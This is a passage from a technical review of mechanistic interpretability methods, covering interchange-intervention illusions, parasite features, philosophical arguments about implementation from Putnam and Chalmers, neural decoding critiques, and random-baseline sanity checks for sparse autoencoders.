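Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, yet swapping a single direction inside it removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the model ignores was removed. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect under the same test. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so these were not failures of generalisation.

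In the most damaging result, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction in it with an even stronger effect than the original. The effect therefore does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such directions interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Earlier layers write information along many directions, with no constraint that later layers use them all. A direction that faithfully describes how the information is stored will therefore usually include a component that later layers don't use.

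They support this with the number-copying network, where even the third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, a swap using this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the obviously correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

That result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps with vectors of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the diagonal then passes too, because its remainder points in the same direction. This network's output depends on only one weighted sum, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates makes the diagonal look like the natural pathway. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual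 stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. GPT-2 solves the task about 92% of the time, so they consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. They add that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% on Makelov and colleagues' measure without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer.

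A second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, has a clearer weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues object, this allows overfitting and tests only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

The reply is right that a direction can be faithful even if part of it is ignored, but it does not explain why the direction in the MLP still works when the MLP's weights are random. One alternative is that the MLP does carry the signal, in two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their construction should work in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and such exact cancellation is unlikely to be that common.

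The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

More recent work focuses on how researchers train the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned direction with a swap of the whole activation, which involves no training. They prove that the effects of separately swapping an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. If swapping one part has a larger effect than swapping the whole, swapping the rest must have an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, that opposite effect would have to be about 55 percentage points.

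Such excesses are common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search selects directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally counteracts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the network's own effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

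A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction isolates the variable. But a direction is not necessarily spurious just because its effect exceeds that of the whole, since the effect of the direction in the residual stream did too, by 17 points.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, considers two directions that a network may use for unrelated purposes. If a map uses one to separate the inputs and the other to steer the output, it appears to find a single variable that does both. This is a parasite feature, and it can arise even when neither direction is normally silent or ignored by all later layers.

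For one coordinate of an invertible linear map, a swap has the form

h' = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)] w

where r is the direction that the map reads, w is the direction that it writes, and r·w = 1. A rotation forces r and w to be the same. Other linear maps can read the separating direction and write as much as necessary along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map matches the network to the algorithm under three conditions:

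- Along the steering direction, readings above a threshold s produce one kind of output, and readings below −s produce the other.
- Along the separating direction, all inputs with the feature lie above a threshold d, and all inputs without it lie below −d.
- The two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (m + s)/2d.

Here m is the size of the largest natural reading along the steering direction, and the gap is the smallest distance between a natural reading and a steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference between two inputs in the same group along the separating direction. The inequality ensures that swaps between groups move the activation far enough to change the output, while swaps within a group do not.

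Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers, and one coordinate of its activation lies between 0.9 and 1.1 when the ones digits produce a carry, and between −1.1 and −0.9 when they don't. A second, unrelated coordinate normally stays within 0.2 of zero. Pushing this second coordinate above 1 raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −1 lowers the answer by 10. With d = 0.9, s = 1 and m = 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the spread is 0.2, so the inequality becomes 4 > 0.67, which is true.

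A map can now add the difference in the first coordinate to the second coordinate. Replacing "no carry" with "carry" raises the second coordinate by at least 1.8, to 1.6 or more, so the answer rises by 10. A swap between two sums with a carry changes it by at most 0.2, so the answer stays the same. Every swap gives the result the usual carrying algorithm predicts, although the network does not use the second coordinate to carry.

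Rotations are more limited because they cannot amplify a difference. The diagonal transfers only half of the difference, so the second coordinate would be between 0.7 and 1.3, and some swaps would fail. The theorem for rotations therefore requires d > m + s, and also limits how much inputs within a group may vary along the two directions. The example would meet these conditions if the first coordinate were twice as large.

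The proofs also require the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm's, a condition the theorems do not state. Swaps within a group leave the output unchanged, so the output after a swap matches the algorithm's only if the original output did. A model that adds correctly meets this condition.

### Gender that controls verbs, and a carried one

Sutter and colleagues first tried to find an absurd variable in Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. In their algorithm, a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". English has no such rule, and the model predicts a singular verb in both cases.

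The researchers used maps that applied a rotation and then an invertible linear map on two coordinates, and they swapped one of those coordinates between sentences. After training on 400 pairs of sentences, these maps let the subject's gender strongly affect the number of the verb in new sentences. Because the model's ordinary answers contradict the algorithm, the researchers trained swaps between subjects of the same gender to have no effect. They measured the change in the odds of the two verb forms, which does not show how often the plural became more likely than the singular.

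Plain rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect in Pythia-1b, but in GPT2-medium they did as well as the more flexible maps. At the best layer, a rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13. Restricting the search to rotations therefore does not reliably prevent false passes.

The second experiment looked for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed in a benchmark for interpretability methods. They suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers may compute whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 = 91 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible maps succeeded at layer 20.

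The maps' success with 10 is weak evidence that the model has a carry variable that rotations had missed, because maps can also be trained to fit rules that no sensible method of addition would use. Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry change the answer by a different number, such as adding 3 when the ones digits produce a carry. For every number from 1 to 9, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time.

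### Checking whether a pathway is real

Mapping the model's outputs can show what the swap is doing. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the plane defined by the two coordinates that their linear map had mixed, and recorded how the output changed at each point. In both suspect cases, the natural activations fell into two clusters along one diagonal, inside a region where moving an activation barely changed the output. The output changed along the perpendicular diagonal.

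For comparison, they made the same map for subject number, which the model does use to choose between singular and plural verbs. Natural activations of singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those of plural subjects lay in the plural region. A faithful truth direction should likewise place true statements in the region where the model answers "True" before anyone intervenes.

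Perpendicular directions are a warning sign, but parasite features can occur without them. The criterion is whether the network processes the two directions independently, though Sutter and colleagues do not formally define independent processing. They suggest asking whether the two properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English. The researcher can also check whether moving along the separating direction shifts the boundary between outputs. The question about training data cannot expose the arithmetic case, because a carry and an increase of 10 are closely related.

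Ablation provides separate evidence that Llama does not depend on the two-dimensional carry subspace to carry. Llama normally answered 99.1% of the additions correctly. Deleting the subspace left accuracy at 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. If Llama depended on the carry subspace, deleting it should have caused errors on many of the sums that need a carry. However, later layers may have compensated for the deletion, and the model could still represent the carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. The same check is impossible for the gender rule because the model never follows it.

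### Activations that never occur naturally

A swap can also mislead by creating an activation that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the activations for one category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps of this kind will produce points outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. It also reports that interventions using distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference vectors shifted activations away from their natural distribution in real models.

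An intervention that moves an activation outside its natural distribution is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if the new activation produces the expected output through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Grant and colleagues construct an example with two categories:

- Category A produces the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
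- Category B produces (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units is active only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, which never happens for these inputs. Adding the difference between the category averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ to 0.5, so the normally inactive unit becomes active and the answer changes to "A". The other two units stay inactive, so the researcher gets the expected answer without learning how the network normally recognises A. Marks and Tegmark's most effective truth direction was also a difference between averages, so its effect on answers could in principle come partly from normally inactive units.

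An intervention that is harmless in one context can produce an unexpected answer in another. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution. They also train alignment maps with a penalty that pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In small artificial tasks, maps trained with only a version of the penalty worked better on new categories. They caution that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways.

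With parasite features, a swap can produce an activation that is entirely natural for a different input, because the network already uses the steering direction for that input. Measuring the activation's distance from the natural distribution as a whole would then reveal nothing unusual. The researcher has to compare it with natural activations that have the same values of the hypothesised variables.

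## Philosophical arguments that any system can be read as computing anything

Philosophers were arguing about a similar result long before Sutter and colleagues proved that every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it if the alignment map is unrestricted. They wanted to know what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain or a laptop, to carry out a particular computation. Many artificial intelligence researchers believed that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Hilary Putnam tried to refute this in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) by proving that every ordinary object runs every program of a simple kind.

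### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each. For example, a three-state automaton might go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out Putnam's construction step by step. Under this construction, a rock counts as running the three-state automaton from 12:00 to 12:06.

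The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₆. Now define

a = s₁ or s₄, b = s₂ or s₅, c = s₃ or s₆

Over six minutes, the rock goes through states a, b, c, a, b and c. If a stands for A, b for B and c for C, the rock has followed the automaton's rule. Its states could also be grouped to match any other automaton of this kind. So if running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have a mind.

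The construction requires the rock's states to be distinct. If the rock were in the same state at 12:00 and at 12:01, that state could not stand for both A and B. The theorem on alignment maps requires injective layers for the same reason.

Searle (1990) made a similar claim in less detail in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle concluded that an object computes something only relative to an observer, and that computation is not intrinsic to physics.

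### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a record of one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from a to b whenever it was in a. It did so at 12:01, but under slightly different conditions it might have ended up in some other state. The same requirement applies to states that never came up in the run. Suppose the automaton has a fourth state, D, which leads to A but which no other state leads to. Some state of the rock must then correspond to D, and the rock must go from that state to a.

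Chalmers also shows how to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably runs through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. When the dial is at 1, successive clock states stand for A, B, C, A and so on, and when it is at 2, they stand for D, A, B, C and so on. Every transition is now reliable, including the one from D, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton of this kind. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

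Adding inputs rules out fewer arbitrary readings than one might expect. If an object records all its inputs, each possible input history leaves it in a different state, and we can group these states as we like. If it also has a dial, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers's example is a machine that outputs zero whatever it receives. With an input memory and a dial, it also implements a machine that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. An injective layer is this kind of memory because it maps different inputs to different states.

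Chalmers therefore requires the automaton's state to be a list of components, each corresponding to a separate region of the object, and the transitions to be right for every combination of component values. A region's next value usually depends on the other regions too, so storing only its own past is not enough. Every region would have to record the whole previous state. With three components, the records would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which no real object could store.

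This condition rules out the rock and the wall. It still allows false implementations that would be impossibly large, which Chalmers would like to exclude with a further condition, perhaps that a uniform mechanism must produce each transition. It also allows one object to implement several automata. Chalmers finds this harmless, since a computer can run several programs at once. Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the idea that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind, because one system might then have several minds.

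In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system matches an automaton's trace, the sequence of states the automaton actually goes through. Chalmers accepts that Putnam's construction does this, but denies that it amounts to implementation. A probe's held-out score is stronger evidence than a trace because it covers new inputs, but like a trace, it covers only activations that occur naturally.

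### Counterfactuals that researchers can run

A researcher can run a network on any input, set any part of its activations and repeat the experiment exactly, whereas nobody can return a rock to its 12:00 state and test it under different conditions. Interchange-intervention accuracy is roughly the share of Chalmers's requirements about what a system would do if it were in a given state that the network meets in a sample of tests.

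However, a perfect score can still come from the alignment map. Chalmers required each component to occupy a separate region of the object. He suspected that this condition was too strict, but warned against simply dropping it. He argued that the requirement of matching parts would lose its force if an arbitrary mapping from the object's whole state could determine each component's value. An unrestricted alignment map is such a mapping.

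Researchers can't simply restore the condition, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. They also can't rely on the problem of growing records to rule out arbitrary readings, because the theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, and a single real number can encode a record of any length.

### Which mappings may count

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm relative to a class of permitted mappings, which re-describe the system. At least one of these mappings must divide the system into parts that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do.

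Their example uses the equality task, where the answer is L == R, with L = (a == b) and R = (c == d). A circuit computes L, and separately computes the answer from all four objects, but has no variable for R. Since R is true exactly when L equals the answer, we can re-describe the circuit as containing R. Under that description, it implements the algorithm that computes both comparisons. But intervening on L alone becomes complicated, because the researcher has to fix L and also rewire the answer so that it depends only on c and d.

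Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that this circuit really uses the algorithm, though many people would deny it. They also accept what the theorem on alignment maps implies for a definition that permits every re-description. Even a contrived mapping guarantees control, because it specifies how to produce each effect the algorithm predicts. For a single network with an exactly defined behaviour, they doubt that anyone could ask for more than this control. But not every implementation provides a good explanation, because researchers usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined.

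Their example is a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, such as two matching items. If the child uses general comparisons, the child should do as well with arrows that point up or down as with faces. If the child fails with arrows, the child's internal state represented sameness only in a limited domain. For language models, they cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task. In one variant, the model has to judge whether a price lies between two numbers after the currency is changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

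Geiger and colleagues see some reason to prefer linear maps, since later parts of a system can easily read linearly encoded information. They know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. But they don't require linearity. Some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, others too restrictive, and the right limits may differ between brains and networks, or between tasks. They want the algorithm to be encoded in parts "native to how the system works", because the system can then handle new inputs in the same way.

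This standard is hard to apply in advance. Reversible networks can match a wrong algorithm even on new objects, so a researcher would have to test predictions about other kinds of change that the map was not trained on.

### The same dispute about brain scans

Neuroscientists train classifiers on brain scans much as interpretability researchers train probes. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the inference that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. The usual defence is that the brain probably reads its own signals through weighted sums, so another part of the brain can read whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between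 two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

The best evidence comes from brain areas whose function is already well known. In one study, a classifier decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. A researcher who relied on these scores would have located motion processing in the wrong area. Failed decoding can also mislead. Single-cell recordings show that certain areas in the macaque brain strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

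Part of the problem is that the smallest volume in a typical scan is more than 2 millimetres across, too large to resolve the columns of cells in V1 that respond to the orientation of lines. Classifiers can still decode orientation, but researchers disagree about how. The classifiers may be using accidental biases in how each volume samples the columns, or activity caused by the edges of the image. Network activations can be recorded without this loss of resolution, but linear probes, like these classifiers, use any signal that helps predict the label.

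In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Thus, even with better measurements, decoding can succeed when the system and the researcher use different codes, as long as one maps systematically onto the other.

Ritchie and colleagues think a decoded signal must do more than predict behaviour, because it can correlate with the information the brain uses without being in a form the brain can use. They want the layout of the activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. In two studies, for example, people responded faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of decisions predicts. A similar test for the truth probe would check whether the probed model answers more confidently about statements further from the boundary. A probe for common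 belief might pass this test too, since models may also be more confident about what most people believe.

### Harding's criteria and the truth probe

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nothing in the tree uses them to represent that age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to distinguish information from representation. For a state to represent something, the system's operations must also be sensitive to what the state is about. Harding turns this kind of distinction into three criteria for language models: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses this information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

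The truth probe meets the information criterion if its loss on new statements is low enough. Whether the model uses this information is harder to test, because nobody knows whether or how the later layers decode truth. Harding uses probes as substitutes for those layers. She considers every successful probe that resembles what the layers could plausibly do, and provisionally includes only linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

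To test whether a model uses a representation of truth when it answers, a researcher could train several truth probes and change an activation until all of them become less certain. Probes for common belief, topic and negation should give nearly the same readings as before. If the probability of "True" for a true statement then falls from 99% towards 50% while that of "False" rises, this supports the claim that the model uses the representation. If the model starts to give answers unrelated to the question, the change has probably damaged something else.

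Testing for misrepresentation requires a statement that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model accepts "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and the truth probes also read "true". The researcher shifts the activation until the truth probes read "false", again keeping the other probes' readings unchanged. If the model now rejects the statement, the original activation misrepresented it. Harding points out that an interchange intervention cannot replace this step, because it copies the activation from another input and so assumes that the model represents that input correctly.

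It is difficult to change the truth probes' outputs while keeping the other probes' outputs the same. If every change to the activation that affects the truth probes also affects the probes for common belief, Harding allows that there may be no fact about whether the activation represents truth or common belief. Researchers also cannot train probes for every other property. Harding recommends including any property that appears in a plausible explanation of the model's behaviour, but this leaves out properties nobody has thought of. Linear probes would also miss any nonlinear way in which later layers decode truth.

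*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria concern only one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. Similarly, a representation of truth should help explain how a model answers questions, summarises articles and corrects mistakes. The paper also uses the map to argue against the misrepresentation criterion. Someone who always reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, so accuracy alone does not explain success. This is a fair objection to making misrepresentation part of the definition of representation, but the Sydney test would still be useful because it can separate truth from common belief.

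### The interpreter's purposes

Geiger and colleagues, who include Harding, describe a deeper problem with misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as the same. This is a mistake relative to the equality algorithm, but not relative to another algorithm that includes the exception and so matches the network perfectly. We can call it an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well.

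One answer is that such choices always depend on what the interpreter wants to know. This view has more support than the example of the rock suggests. Chalmers himself found no objective line between natural and unnatural physical states that would exclude Putnam's groupings. Harding holds that the amount of evidence needed to call something a representation depends on what researchers want to explain. The usual reasons for preferring a simple algorithm also concern its users, who can understand it and make predictions with it. On this view, someone building an alarm for false statements about cities and someone studying popular misconceptions could reasonably give the same direction different names.

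However, Chalmers grants that the interpreter's purposes can determine which description of a system we choose, while insisting that the description's accuracy is an objective matter. Our purposes may lead us to ask whether the truth probe fails on popular falsehoods, but they don't affect the answer.

The standard for what counts as an error may also come from outside the interpreter. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a larger system corrects some of the network's outputs as errors, the simpler algorithm may be an ideal that the network is being corrected towards. Training could provide such corrections for a language model, but Harding notes that models are trained in several stages with different objectives. Training to predict human text can penalise a model for rejecting a falsehood that people often repeat, while later training for accuracy may penalise it for accepting the same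 falsehood.

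## Whether dictionary features beat random ones

Harding's tests can only cover properties that a researcher has thought of. Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid this limit because they learn directions without labels, but the names researchers give those directions afterwards can be as spurious as a probe's label. Researchers have checked these names, as well as benchmark scores, by running the same analysis on untrained networks and on dictionaries with random parts.

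### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a network represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates. Each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present at once. If this is right, every activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the autoencoder is meant to recover that list.

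Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained such autoencoders on small language models. In the general form of the method, an encoder turns the activation h into a list c of feature strengths, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

c = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec c + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, a dictionary 32 times as large has 131,072 features. Training minimises

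L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, which keeps most strengths at zero, and α sets the balance between the two. Newer designs often limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k strongest features for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

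Neither term of the loss depends on what later layers do with the activation. An autoencoder can therefore reach a low loss by finding regularities in the text that the activations happen to preserve.

### How features get their names

To label a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. They then ask a language model to predict from this label alone where the feature will be active in other passages. Cunningham and colleagues used the correlation between predicted and actual strengths as the score. In one dictionary, the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, while a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. On average, their features scored much higher than random directions in early layers, but the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Later studies mostly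 use a test that takes less compute, in which the model only predicts whether the feature is active.

A low score could come from a poor label or from a feature that is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that this kind of scoring makes it hard to separate the two.

A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the text alone may explain this. For example, the label "the word Denver" would score perfectly for a feature that is active only on that word. But any network that assigns each word a fixed vector has a direction for "Denver", even if it has learned no geography. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) adds that even an accurate label cannot specify how the model's computation changes when the feature is active. It proposes studying the weights that connect a feature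 to the rest of the model and then checking the predicted effect by ablation.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network baseline to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on activations from each trained model and from three random versions of it:

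- the model's own weights before any training;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix;
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained word vectors left in place.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score the labels, it read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for trained and random networks.

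The control suggests that the autoencoders need little more than a consistent vector for each token. Heap and colleagues show why random weights might preserve such structure. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, h = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wh = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse strengths z, so an autoencoder can still recover z. In small experiments, random nonlinear layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

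What did differ was how many tokens a feature responded to. As a rough measure of abstractness, Heap and colleagues propose the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top passages. A feature that is active only on "Denver" has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

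A feature is a better candidate for an abstract concept if it has both high entropy and a label that predicts it well. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control's features had consistently high entropy but no coherent meaning. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues found features with both properties only in the trained version.

Their examples also show that a label can mislead. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in all its top passages, which mentioned Tony Stark, the city of Starkville and a lighting company. Its label instead described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

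In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, defenders of sparse autoencoders blamed the evaluation rather than the method. They argued that single-token features are the easiest to label, so a random network can score well with those alone. One commenter noted that the sampled features from random networks in the paper's appendix were all of this kind. The discussion also cites a test that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others.

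Heap and colleagues largely agree. They leave open whether autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, and claim only that average label scores do not show it. The defence therefore works for studies that examine individual features closely, but not for those that rely on the average score.

### Recovering known features

Heap and colleagues randomised the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested the autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with synthetic data whose true features they knew, building each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

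In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to identify them. The other three designs rebuilt the activations in a different way.

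The harder setting was closer to what researchers see in practice, with some features appearing in about 6% of activations and others in only about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A rare feature contributes very little to the average reconstruction error, so training does little to make the autoencoder learn it. If a model represents a rare behaviour such as deception with a rare feature, an autoencoder could miss it and still reconstruct the activations well.

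The synthetic features were independent, unlike those of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again recovered the features best.

### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions stay at random values, and only the encoder and the constants learn.
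- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They used three tests besides reconstruction. The first measured how accurately a feature's label predicted whether the feature was active in a passage. The second, sparse probing, picked the feature that best distinguished examples of a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trained a probe on that feature alone. The third, causal editing, copied selected feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

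The best frozen versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
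|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single frozen version came this close on every test. The frozen decoder scored the 0.69 on sparse probing but did badly on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored the 0.73 on causal editing but did worse on probing. Across all models and layers, full training's advantage was small, but it was significant in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing.

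The causal editing scores are also less impressive than they look. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The test could therefore hardly have separated good features from useless ones in that model.

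The frozen versions also learn more than the word "random" suggests, because two of the three train the encoder freely. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and a label's score depends only on that timing. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the BatchTopK features had label scores above 0.7, so interpretability depends on training more than the headline comparison implies.

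The soft-frozen decoder can learn part of each direction too. At its limit, a direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and can still reach 0.6 with a given concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction matching the concept within this limit is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but that figure covers only exact matches. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the concept. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but one-feature probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Evidently, the decoder needs to learn very little to score well on probing and causal editing.

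Frozen versions of TopK also stayed competitive on real activations, so TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't guarantee that it finds a language model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that individual features have to mean something because researchers label and steer them individually. This answers the possible objection that features work in groups and that testing them singly is unfair. They add that probes on five features reduced the problem only slightly, with the best frozen versions 3.0 to 7.9% behind the trained ones.

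### What the benchmarks miss

If random and trained dictionaries both score about 0.9 on interpretability, a score of 0.9 cannot establish that a dictionary's features are meaningful. The trained dictionary's features may still be meaningful, since a weak test can give a good and a bad dictionary the same score. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

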